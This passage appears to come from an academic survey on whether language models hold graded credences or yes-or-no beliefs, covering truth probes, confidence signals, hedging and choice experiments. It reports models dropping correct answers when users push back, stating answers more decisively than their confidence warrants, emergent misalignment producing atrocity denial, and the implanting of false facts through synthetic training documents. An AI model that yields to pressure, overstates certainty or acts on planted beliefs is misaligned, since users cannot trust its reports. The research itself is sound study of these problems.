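This conclusion is too strong, because a single truth axis could produce the same result. Suppose a model's activations consisted of two numbers, one for truth and one for familiarity, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, 0). The average of the false and invented groups is (−0.5, 0.5), so a simple probe for "true" points from there to (1, 1), along (1.5, 0.5). The probe for "false" likewise points along (−1.5, 0.5). The cosine between them is −0.8 rather than −1, even though truth and falsehood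 are exact opposites in this model, because both probes also have to exclude the invented statements and so point partly towards familiarity.

### Suspension, a middling credence or an unfamiliar name

"Neither" could mean that a model suspends judgement, that it has a middling credence, or just that it doesn't recognise a name. A middling credence doesn't fit the statements about invented cities well. Someone who has never heard of Staakess should think it unlikely to be in any particular country, so she should have a low credence that it is in Marbate and a high credence that it is not. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad label both statements "neither", so to the extent that the probe reproduces these labels, it is detecting something other than middling credence.

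It is harder to separate suspension from unfamiliarity. Every statement in the third class contains made-up words, and the others generally do not, so a probe could succeed just by detecting strange names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation and suggest using facts from after a model's training or questions on which people are uncertain. Other statements would separate the three interpretations more directly. The table gives the verdict one would expect on each:

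| Statement | Suspension | Middling credence | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even | Neither | Neither | True or false |
| Ticket 7 of 100 in a fair lottery will lose | Neither, if the model suspends judgement on single tickets | True | True |
| Staakess is in Marbate | Neither | False | Neither |
| Staakess is in Marbate or it is not | True | True | Neither |

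In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented statements with familiar fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which comes from a television cartoon. In one test, they put 100 statements of one kind before a question about a real fact and checked whether the model still called the fact true. Across 21 models, the invented statements often made models abandon over half of their true answers, and generally more than the fictional statements did.

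Familiarity therefore affects the probe's output even among statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Unfamiliarity is the simplest explanation of the evidence so far, but not the only one, since a model may treat a claim about a cartoon as true within the story. A researcher should not record "neither" as suspended judgment until a probe also returns it for familiar questions that nobody can answer.

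A probe that passed that test would be valuable for a belief-set read-out because it could distinguish disbelief from the absence of any view, whereas a plain "no" from the model could mean either. But the third class makes credences harder to read out. Suppose the probe gives "true" 0.4, "false" 0.1 and "neither" 0.5. It gives us no reason to prefer any of three possible credences: 0.4, if we use the probability of "true" directly, as in the measurements of graded stability; 0.8, if we ignore "neither" and divide 0.4 by 0.5; or 0.65, if we split "neither" equally between the other two.

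### Accuracy and stated confidence

Researchers can train a probe on a graded property of the model instead of yes-or-no labels. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activations. For the pre-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual shares, although the prompt did not mention confidence.

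This is better evidence of graded information than a truth probe can provide, but the share of correct answers is not a credence in any particular answer. If a model gives the same wrong answer all 50 times, its share is 0, even though it may be certain of that answer. The probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, perhaps by detecting how difficult the question is.

Miao and Ungar trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model states when asked how likely it is to answer correctly. This probe explained 85 per cent of the variation on new questions, compared with 55 per cent for the first. Yet the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. They infer that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it reports.

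Finding two perpendicular directions does not show that a model encodes two separate signals. If two numbers in the activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular directions, but their scores always agree. Directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions also tend to be nearly perpendicular. To show that the signals are separate, researchers need to find cases where they disagree, or change one without changing the other.

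The relation between the confidence and correctness directions also depends on how one measures it. Miao and Ungar calculated a second pair of directions by subtracting average activations, for example those for low stated confidence from those for high. The cosine between the two directions reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. In the second case, activations associated with high confidence tended to be those associated with wrong answers, which Miao and Ungar call *reasoning contamination*. A read-out that worked with one prompt could therefore rank the model's answers in the wrong order with another.

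Researchers can test whether a direction has any effect by adding it to the activations while a model runs, which is called steering. On mathematics problems, steering Mistral-7B one way raised its average stated confidence from 65 per cent to 99 per cent, and steering it the opposite way lowered the average to 23 per cent. The model was only rating its confidence, not solving the problems, so a researcher can change the number it reports without giving it any evidence about the answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that steering just after the answer also shifts the stated confidence, while steering at the first token of the answer or at control positions has no effect. The model apparently computes its confidence before it reaches the position where it writes the number.

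*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) comes closer to the necessary test. In Gemma 4 31B, the researchers find one direction for stated confidence, *v*, and another for confidence derived from token probabilities, *t*. They remove from each the part it shares with the other. For stated confidence, this leaves

*v* − [(*v* · *t*) / (*t* · *t*)] *t*,

which is perpendicular to *t*. They then steer the model along what remains, to find out what each signal does without the other, including whether it makes the model withhold an answer. Experiments of this kind could show whether a model has outright belief and credence as separate attitudes.

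### Four signals in one conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, looks for cases where confidence signals disagree. A model answers a short factual question, and then the user asks it to answer again, agrees with it, or rejects its answer and suggests another. Tran measures four signals before and after the user's message. The first is the confidence the model states. The second is the likelihood of its answer, an average over the token probabilities. The third is the score of a linear probe, trained on the first answers to predict whether they are correct and then left unchanged. The fourth, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when it has to say whether its own answer is true or false, which is close to Hofweber and colleagues' measure of assent. These are the average changes for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions:

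| User's message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Suggests the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

The first row is the most informative because asking again provides almost no evidence about the answer, so a credence should hardly change. Only P(True) is this stable. In the last two rows, the model often changes its answer, so the figures partly compare its confidence in two different propositions.

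In 81 cases, Qwen gave a wrong answer and was still wrong after the user asked again, yet the probe's score rose by 0.38 on average. The rise was 0.32 when Tran retrained the probe without the test questions. He concludes that in this model the probe follows the answer the model keeps, not the truth. After users suggested wrong answers, the probability that the probe ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one fell from 0.85 to 0.65.

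The result for persistent mistakes held for Llama-3-8B on questions outside the probe's training data, but it did not hold reliably for four other models. Tran's original hypotheses also failed, and he presents the comparison of signals as exploratory.

He argues that signals that respond to different messages and disagree about the same conversation cannot all estimate one underlying confidence. This rules out taking them all at face value, but they could still reflect a single credence, each with its own distortion. For instance, the likelihood may rise because a model easily repeats itself, and Qwen's stated confidence seems to fall just because the conversation gets longer. A credence read-out would then have to account for these distortions, not just average the four numbers.

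The persistent mistakes look more like outright beliefs, because asking the question in a new conversation corrected none of the 81, whereas telling Qwen the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 per cent, depending on the wording. But when the user simply stated a wrong answer, 77 of the 200 answers also went from right to wrong. A belief-set read-out could record what the model asserts at each point, but an answer that stays the same when nobody contradicts it may change when someone does.

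### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also test a truth probe by giving a model a false belief and checking whether the probe detects it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B, including that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To instill a fact, they tried a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the weights, and further training on 40,000 documents written by a language model, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the fact is true. The direct edits performed poorly throughout.

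The researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and tested it on two answers to the same question, one with the implanted fact and one with the real fact. For most facts, both the prompt and the documents caused the probe to classify the implanted answer as true and the real one as false. The exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

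Models given a persuasive prompt used the false fact in their work but often gave it up when told to reason from first principles or when another model argued against it, while models trained on the documents generally kept it. Yet a belief-set read-out based on the ordinary probe would contain the same entry for both. In Chalmers's terms, the probe may have detected a judgement in the prompted models that lasts only while the prompt is present, whereas training on the documents had changed a stored belief.

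In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and added 20 ordinary facts. They trained *adversarial* probes to tell true from false on all but one of these facts, then tested the probes on the one left out. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones implanted through the documents, including all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended.

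A probe might pick out an implanted fact even if the model believes it. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have used this difference. Adding implanted true facts controls for some effects of the training, but not for everything that distinguishes the false ones.

These tests also don't measure how strongly a model believes a fact. They count how often the probe returns a particular answer, so credences of 0.6 and 0.99 could produce the same result. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. On Schwitzgebel's view, this is a borderline case of belief.

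### Playing Darwin

A model can also assert falsehoods because it is playing a character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play ten historical figures and five typical people from past eras, and collected claims that are false today but that the characters would have believed. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves".

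They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They then compared three kinds of training. The first used 300 answers in character. The second, called character training, also taught the model to describe itself as the character. The third produced *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on many other subjects. For that model they tested other falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. The behavioural figures show how often Llama 3.3 70B defended a false claim when challenged and how often it reasoned from such claims:

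| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on answers in character, the model almost always identified itself as the character, but its probe scores hardly changed. Prompting alone also produced convincing characters and changed the scores little. If the character were Darwin, a read-out based on what the model says would list Darwin's beliefs, while one based on the probe would mostly list the model's own. Character training is harder to classify because the character-trained model defended false claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but its probe scores had risen less than half as much.

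This seems to conflict with the finding that a prompt can make a truth probe classify an implanted fact as true, but the prompts differed. Slocum and colleagues wrote theirs to convince the model that the fact was true, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model a role to play. A model might well change its judgement in response to apparent evidence but not when playing a role, which would be the difference between believing and pretending. The experiments do not isolate that difference, because they also used different facts and measured different things. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

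The scores only locate a statement between two averages, so it would be wrong to read them as credences. After training on answers in character, the characters' false beliefs had an average score of 0.43, which implies an average of about 0.38 before training. That earlier average does not mean the model was 38 per cent confident in the aether, because plausible falsehoods may lie closer to true statements for reasons unrelated to confidence.

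The averages also don't distinguish graded belief from outright belief. An average could rise by 0.28 because every false claim moved 28% of the way towards the true statements, or because 28% of the false claims moved all the way and the rest didn't move. The first would look like a general change in credences, and the second like new entries in a belief set. To find out which had happened, a researcher would have to compare the scores of individual statements before and after the training.

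## What a plain statement, a hedge or a percentage expresses

A model's activations don't settle whether its beliefs are graded, but its sentences look less ambiguous. When asked for the capital of Australia, a chatbot usually writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", without a "probably" or a percentage. If such sentences accurately reflect a model's internal state, models have yes-or-no beliefs, and a researcher could compile a belief set by listing what a model asserts.

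### How decoding hides uncertainty

Decoding is the step in which software turns a model's token probabilities into text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Suppose a user asks two models when a bridge opened, and each year is a single token. (The figures are invented.)

| Year | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 1932 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
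| 1929 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 1934 | 0.20 | 0.003 |

Both models write "The bridge opened in 1931." Model A does so because it gives 1931 a slightly higher probability than 1932, although it gives the years other than 1931 a combined probability of 0.65. Model B gives those years a combined probability of only 0.01.

If the models sampled their answers in proportion to these probabilities, Model A would name 1931 in about 35 conversations out of 100. But it would state its answer without a hedge every time, so a reader could tell the models apart only by asking repeatedly.

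Greedy decoding can also remove hedges, which are words such as "probably" or "I think" that soften a claim. Suppose Model A has a probability of 0.30 of starting its reply with "I think", Model B has a probability of 0.01, and another opening is more probable for both. Model A is more inclined to hedge, but neither model writes "I think" under greedy decoding. A lack of hedges in greedily decoded text therefore doesn't show that a model has no tendency to hedge when it is unsure.

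### Three accounts of a plain statement

Whether Model A's sentence misrepresents its state depends on what a plain statement expresses. The philosopher Timothy Williamson separates outright belief entirely from high credence. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* (Williamson 2020), Lottie has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a single winner. Her credence that her ticket will lose is 0.9999, and she bets accordingly, but she is careful not to form a belief about whether it will lose. When the ticket wins, Williamson argues, Lottie has made no mistake, since she believed only that the chance of losing was 0.9999, which was true. An outright belief that she would lose would have been false, so her high credence can't have been an outright belief.

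He thinks even a credence of 1 is not enough. If someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times, the probability of at least one tails is 1, yet every toss could land heads. If that happened, a person who believed only that the probability was 1 would again have made no mistake. One can resist both arguments by insisting that these people did have a false belief, though a reasonable one.

For Williamson, believing something outright involves being disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. This disposition comes in degrees, since people may rely on a proposition when little is at stake but not when a lot is. These degrees are not credences, because Lottie may have a very high credence that her ticket will lose and still be completely unwilling to rely on that premise. People can also rely on a proposition in some calculations without believing it, as engineers do when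 they use Newtonian mechanics, which they know to be strictly false.

Once Model A has written "1931", the sentence is part of the text it continues, and it may calculate the bridge's age from that date. But if it would calculate from 1932 in the next conversation, it relies on 1931 only in this one and hardly has the general disposition that Williamson has in mind.

Sarah Moss instead treats plain statements as approximations. People say "Jones arrived at 3:00" when she arrived at 2:58, and nobody objects unless the two minutes matter. In *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (Moss 2019), she argues that "Jones smokes" likewise conveys that this is close enough to certain. How close it has to be depends on the conversation. Phrases such as "it's certain that" tighten the standard, just as "exactly" does for times. A precise number can also tighten it, which helps explain why "Jones smokes and it's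 .9 likely that she smokes" sounds odd.

On Moss's account, a model that first says "The bridge opened in 1931" and then, when asked for its confidence, says "90 per cent" has not necessarily contradicted itself or changed its mind. The request for a number may have raised the standard.

On a third account, similar to the Lockean thesis, a plain statement expresses a credence above a fixed threshold, and the speaker should hedge whenever her credence is lower, whatever the subject or the stakes.

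The accounts give different advice to someone deciding whether to hedge:

| What she might say | Outright belief (Williamson) | Loose speech (Moss) | Threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date she has looked up, credence 0.99, in casual conversation | Speak plainly if she would rely on it | Speak plainly | Speak plainly |
| The same date, when a legal deadline depends on it | Hedge if she would no longer rely on it | Hedge if 0.99 is no longer close enough to certainty | Speak plainly |
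| "My ticket will lose", credence 0.9999 | Hedge, if she has Lottie's attitude | Speak plainly, unless the standard is very strict | Speak plainly |

On all three accounts, Model A should hedge if its credence that the bridge opened in 1931 is 0.35. A researcher who added that claim to the model's belief set just because the model wrote it would be wrong even by the standards of those who take outright belief most seriously.

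### What hedges convey

Hedges can also express more than one kind of claim. Williamson notes that "Probably she is in Spain" makes a tentative claim about where she is, whereas "It is probable that she is in Spain" makes a firm claim about a probability. One can deny the second by saying "It is not probable that she is in Spain", but "It is not the case that probably she is in Spain" sounds wrong. A belief-set read-out could record the firm claim as an outright belief about a probability, but there is no obvious way for it to record the tentative one. Moss would take "Jones probably smokes" to express a high credence directly, without the speaker having to believe anything about her own evidence.

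A sentence can reveal a speaker's confidence even if it is not about her confidence. *Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* (2021) explains how. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker is sure a restaurant is close and that she is unsure. A speaker who was sure would nearly always say "It's close." If she would say "It might be close" with a probability of 0.05 when sure and 0.90 when unsure (again, invented figures), then hearing "might" raises the listener's credence that she is unsure from 0.50 to

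0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

The inference depends on what the speaker would have said if she were unsure. If she would have spoken plainly either way, a plain statement leaves the listener at 0.50. The same is true of a language model, so researchers must check whether its wording changes with its confidence before they infer anything from the wording.

### How people use the word "believes"

People may also treat belief as a matter of probability when they describe someone else. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, studied this with a computer game in which a player walks through a maze to reach one of four gems. Locked doors block some gems, and the keys are in closed boxes. The researchers showed 100 people animations of the player in 9 of 18 scenarios each. Participants rated sentences such as "The player believes that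 there is a red key in box 1" from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

The researchers compared these ratings with a Bayesian model of the observer. The model considers every combination of goal and box contents and gives more weight to those that would make the player's moves efficient. For example, if the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, the player probably doesn't believe that box 1 contains one. The model then calculates the probability of each sentence about the player's beliefs. Its results correlated with the human ratings at 0.92. A version that ignored planning and assumed that the player always moves closer to the gem reached at most 0.19.

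This close fit doesn't show that "believes" refers to a credence. The researchers assumed that the player knew what was in every box, so the probabilities describe the observer's uncertainty about the player. An observer can be 70 per cent sure that someone believes something outright. The ratings also didn't behave quite like ordinary probabilities. "A red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more arrangements than "a red key in box 1", but participants did not seem to rate it higher for that reason. They responded to how strongly the player's moves supported a sentence. When the researchers instead treated all arrangements as equally likely at the start, the correlation fell to 0.86.

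Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, gave the player uncertain and false beliefs as well. In their model, a player "believes" a claim if the player's probability for it is at least 0.75. The researchers chose this threshold, along with 0.20 for "might", 0.70 for "likely" and 0.95 for "certain", to fit the ratings of about 200 people. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with 0.52 for the best result from GPT-4o, which received descriptions of the same scenes.

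This supports the idea that a threshold can describe how people use "believes", but it is weak evidence for 0.75 in particular. To keep the calculation manageable, the simulated player starts by dividing its confidence into three equal parts and distributing them over the possible arrangements, so its initial probability for any claim can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. For these initial beliefs, thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 both require a probability of 1, so the results can't distinguish belief at 75 per cent from belief as certainty. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that their model keeps thresholds fixed across contexts, whereas Moss's account would require them to change.

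### Whether models hedge when they are unsure

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared how sure models sounded with how consistently they answered. They asked five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, factual questions and used greedy decoding to get one answer to each. They then sampled 20 more answers. The model's *confidence* in its first answer is the share of the samples that do not contradict it. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give the answer from its wording alone, as estimated by another language model. The score for one answer is

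faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

A flat statement has a decisiveness of about 1. If Model A answered "1931" and 13 of the 20 samples named other years, its confidence and faithfulness would both be 0.35. Model B would score about 0.99 for the same sentence.

Under the standard prompt, none of the models hedged, even when their sampled answers conflicted, so in these tests you couldn't tell how confident a model was from a plain answer. When told to express uncertainty, some models did, but they often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

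To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges gets about 0.5 on this measure. With the standard prompt the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and the best result with any prompt was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra. Even 0.70 doesn't show that a model's wording tracks its confidence, because a model that gave every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. A correlation between decisiveness and confidence is better evidence of tracking, and in this experiment it was weak.

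These models are now old, and the test assumes that a model uses hedges as people do. A model might consistently write "perhaps" when it is fairly confident and "likely" when it is not, and researchers could then learn what its hedges mean. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 sets of questions and told them to hedge when uncertain. For each hedge, they calculated a model's average confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge, again measuring confidence by sampling. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

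The models' hedges were a crude guide to their confidence. Different hedges had similar average confidence, although the models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. The spread of the averages was between 8 and 29 per cent of their mean, depending on the model. For GPT-5 it was 16 per cent, so if the mean were 0.80, most of the averages would lie between roughly 0.67 and 0.93. The hedges also changed meaning between subjects. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's averages from one set of questions to estimate its confidence on new questions of the same kind, the estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.26 on other kinds of questions.

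Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across subjects, which suggests that the hedges express different degrees of confidence. But much of this agreement came from the difference between hedged and plain sentences. When the researchers left out the plain sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the small Qwen3-1.7B, however, it barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

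When these models follow an instruction to hedge, whether they hedge at all is often the most reliable information in their wording. This resembles a yes-or-no belief set, with plain sentences for what the model believes and hedged ones for everything else. But these results are averages, and a model can have low confidence in an individual plain sentence, so not every plain sentence expresses an outright belief.

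A model's wording also depends on things other than its confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. It also describes evidence that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a situation is severe or the user sounds anxious. If models followed Moss's account, one would expect the opposite, because higher stakes usually call for more precision about how certain something is.

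### How training changes the tone

Developers can make a model sound less sure without making it less confident. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two ordinary chat models with versions that had received further training on long worked solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1. They scored the decisiveness of each step in the models' reasoning and estimated internal confidence in two ways. One estimate measures how strongly the next-token probabilities favour a few candidates. The other combines token probabilities with activations and carries doubt forward from earlier steps. These are the averages for graduate-level questions:

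| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from tokens | Confidence using activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 0.959 | 0.909 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on solutions | 0.584 | 0.822 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 0.804 | 0.739 | 0.841 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on solutions | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.888 |

Decisiveness dropped by more than a third in both cases. Three of the four confidence estimates rose, and the fourth fell much less than decisiveness did. The retrained models wrote more hesitations and corrections, probably because the solutions they learned from contained them. Someone who read these phrases as reports of low credence would conclude that training had made the models doubtful. But the comparison covers reasoning steps, where expressing doubt can be a way of checking a step, so it does not show that the final answers are equally misleading.

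Other training had the opposite effect. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sounded more certain than the standard version, but its token-based confidence was lower. As a result, its wording matched its confidence better.

Confident wording can also reflect a model's internal confidence, even when that confidence is far too high. On a very hard set of expert questions, the version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 had an average decisiveness of 0.68, close to its average internal confidence, which was between 0.65 and 0.73 depending on the estimate. It answered 6 per cent of the questions correctly.

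The comparison is only as reliable as the estimates of confidence, and these differ. Gani and colleagues also used a third method, in which the model continues its reasoning ten times from the same point and a judge counts how many continuations agree with the original step. Across individual steps, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the token-based estimate, 0.21 with the activation-based estimate and 0.16 with repeated sampling. The first figure may be higher partly because hesitant wording itself makes the next word harder to predict. All three correlations are too low for a researcher to tell how confident a model is in a particular step from how sure it sounds.

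### Percentages

A percentage can state an outright belief about a chance, such as the belief that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. On Moss's account, it can also express a credence itself, as when someone says that it is 0.9 likely that Jones smokes. A researcher therefore can't decide between credences and a belief set by counting how often a model writes numbers.

A percentage may not convey much either, because one that stays about the same however good the model's answers are is no more informative than a plain statement from a model that never hedges. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a 2023 experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94 per cent in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were.

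More recent work tries to train models to report their uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes a model on answers whose hedges match its sampled confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), Liu, Caciularu and colleagues have a model write several answers to a question and give each sentence a numerical confidence score. The training rewards both correct answers and scores that match how consistently the model makes the same claim when it answers again. The model also predicts how well its scores will match. Among the answers with better-than-average matches, those with more accurate predictions influence the training more. Another language model then rewrites the text, turning each score into a suitable hedge.

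Liu and colleagues report that the method matched the confidence a model expresses to its internal confidence better than earlier methods did on a wide range of tasks, and that the extra use of the model's predictions improved results by up to 63 per cent over standard reinforcement learning. If Model A learned this perfectly, it would write "1931" with a score of 35 per cent, and the rewriting step would add something like "possibly". Its sentences would then express the degree of confidence that decoding had hidden.

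But what the number means depends on how the model was trained. A score of 35 per cent would measure how consistently Model A gives the same answer, which is its credence only if consistency measures credence. A model may repeat an answer just because people often write it, as when models call bananas green. Whether stated probabilities also predict a model's decisions is a separate question.

### Which read-out fits the sentences

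Models mostly assert things without qualification, so a belief set matches the form of most of what they write. When they hedge, the difference between plain and hedged sentences is usually more stable than the differences between hedges. A list of assertions is the natural record for someone who wants to know what a model will tell its users.

Credences represent the information behind a model's sentences better than yes-or-no beliefs do. Someone who knows Model A's probabilities and decoding method can work out that it will write "1931", but someone who sees only the sentence can't tell whether the probability was 0.35 or 0.99. That probability may not be a credence in the full sense, and researchers can't attach a precise number to a belief until the different estimates of confidence agree. Even so, a researcher who wants a belief set should ask each question many times, in different words,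 and leave out any answer the model often contradicts, rather than simply copy down its assertions.

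## Do a model's choices follow one degree of belief?

The warden's decision about the drug depended on whether her credence that Tweety is a bird was 0.95 or 0.99, although she would have said the same sentence either way. Choices can reveal such differences because the best choice depends on the stakes. If a model has a credence in a proposition, that one number should help explain its choices at many different odds. An agent with only outright beliefs would treat the proposition as true, false or open whatever the odds.

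### One patient, sixteen prompts

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder test whether a single degree of belief can account for a model's choices. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model uses data from a US health survey to consider whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. One patient is a 70-year-old man with neither high blood pressure nor diabetes. In the second, it reads a transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the others, and considers whether one player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and considers which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

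For each case, the researchers used 16 prompts, each containing the whole case. Three prompts were about how likely the disease was. One of these required a number from 0 to 1, one a reply on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one a choice between five ranges of probability. A fourth prompt required a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 were decisions with numbers attached, in three framings with four versions each.

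The three framings are equivalent for anyone who maximizes expected points. Suppose the model has a credence of *p* that the patient has the disease. A bet that gains *r* points if he has it and loses 1 point if he does not has an expected value of

*rp* − (1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). At odds of 2:1, the model should therefore accept the bet if its credence is above one third. In the second framing, failing to screen a sick patient costs *r* times as much as screening a healthy one. Not screening has an expected cost of *rp* and screening has one of 1 − *p*, so the model should screen above the same threshold. With a double cost for missed cases, this is again one third. The third framing simply states the rule, for example that the patient should be screened if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 per cent. The other versions use values of 4, 9 and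 19 for *r*, which give thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 per cent.

### From one number to a choice

Smolin and Wilder assume that a model has one hidden number, *z*, for each case. It lies between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. They assume that once *z* is fixed, the 16 answers vary independently, so anything the answers have in common must come from *z*. The probability that the model says yes to decision *j* is given by

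logit Pr(yes) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* logit(*z*),

where logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*). The researchers estimate *αⱼ* and *βⱼ* from the model's answers and require *βⱼ* to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) equals −*αⱼ*/*βⱼ*, which gives its actual threshold for that decision.

The size of *βⱼ* determines how sharp the threshold is. Take a threshold of 0.20. If *βⱼ* is 2, the model says yes with a probability of 0.16 when *z* is 0.10 and 0.88 when *z* is 0.40. If *βⱼ* is 8, these probabilities are about 0.002 and 0.9996, and the model behaves almost as if it followed a strict rule. (The values of *βⱼ* are invented.)

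This equation is deliberately too restrictive to fit most strange behaviour. A complicated enough decoding rule could turn one number into any pattern of answers, so a good fit would not be evidence of a single degree of belief. Wilder argues in an essay on the psychology of language models that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He thinks we have to compare its behaviour with what a rational agent would do, because any behaviour looks rational if we attribute bizarre enough beliefs and preferences to the agent. Savage's theorem sets such a standard, but it applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy all its axioms. The equation also covers agents that are only close to rational and make noisy choices.

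### How much the number predicts

To test the idea, the researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict others. They predicted all 13 decisions from the three answers about likelihood, and also predicted those three answers from the decisions. They tested the predictions on cases they had not used to fit the equations.

For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance index between 0.80 and 0.95. This index measures how often the predictions put cases in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The predictions also explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Their chance of saying yes rose only weakly with *z*, with a lot of noise.

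The index can be high even when a model's choices contradict its stated probabilities, because each decision has its own *αⱼ*. Suppose a model always declines 2:1 bets when its stated probability is below 0.60. Declining at 0.45 contradicts the probability it states, but *z* still predicts its choices perfectly, because the equation sets the threshold at 0.60. A high score therefore shows that one quantity orders the cases in the same way for every decision, but not that the model uses that quantity as a probability.

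A harder test removes most of this freedom. For the 12 decisions with numbers attached, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate equations with one that measures how far *z* lies from the threshold *τ* implied by the prompt:

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)].

They fitted it to two of the three framings, or two of the three subject areas, and predicted the third. For the best models, the predictions explained about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation, even when both the framing and the subject area were new. The predictions were significantly less accurate for weaker models.

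The researchers compare Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra in detail. GPT-5.6 Terra, the most capable of the three, had actual thresholds closest to the instructed ones and gave nearly the same results in all three framings. The weaker models treated equivalent problems differently and often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision in another framing. The researchers note that risk aversion could explain this. They suggest that weaker models can still have degrees of belief but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities.

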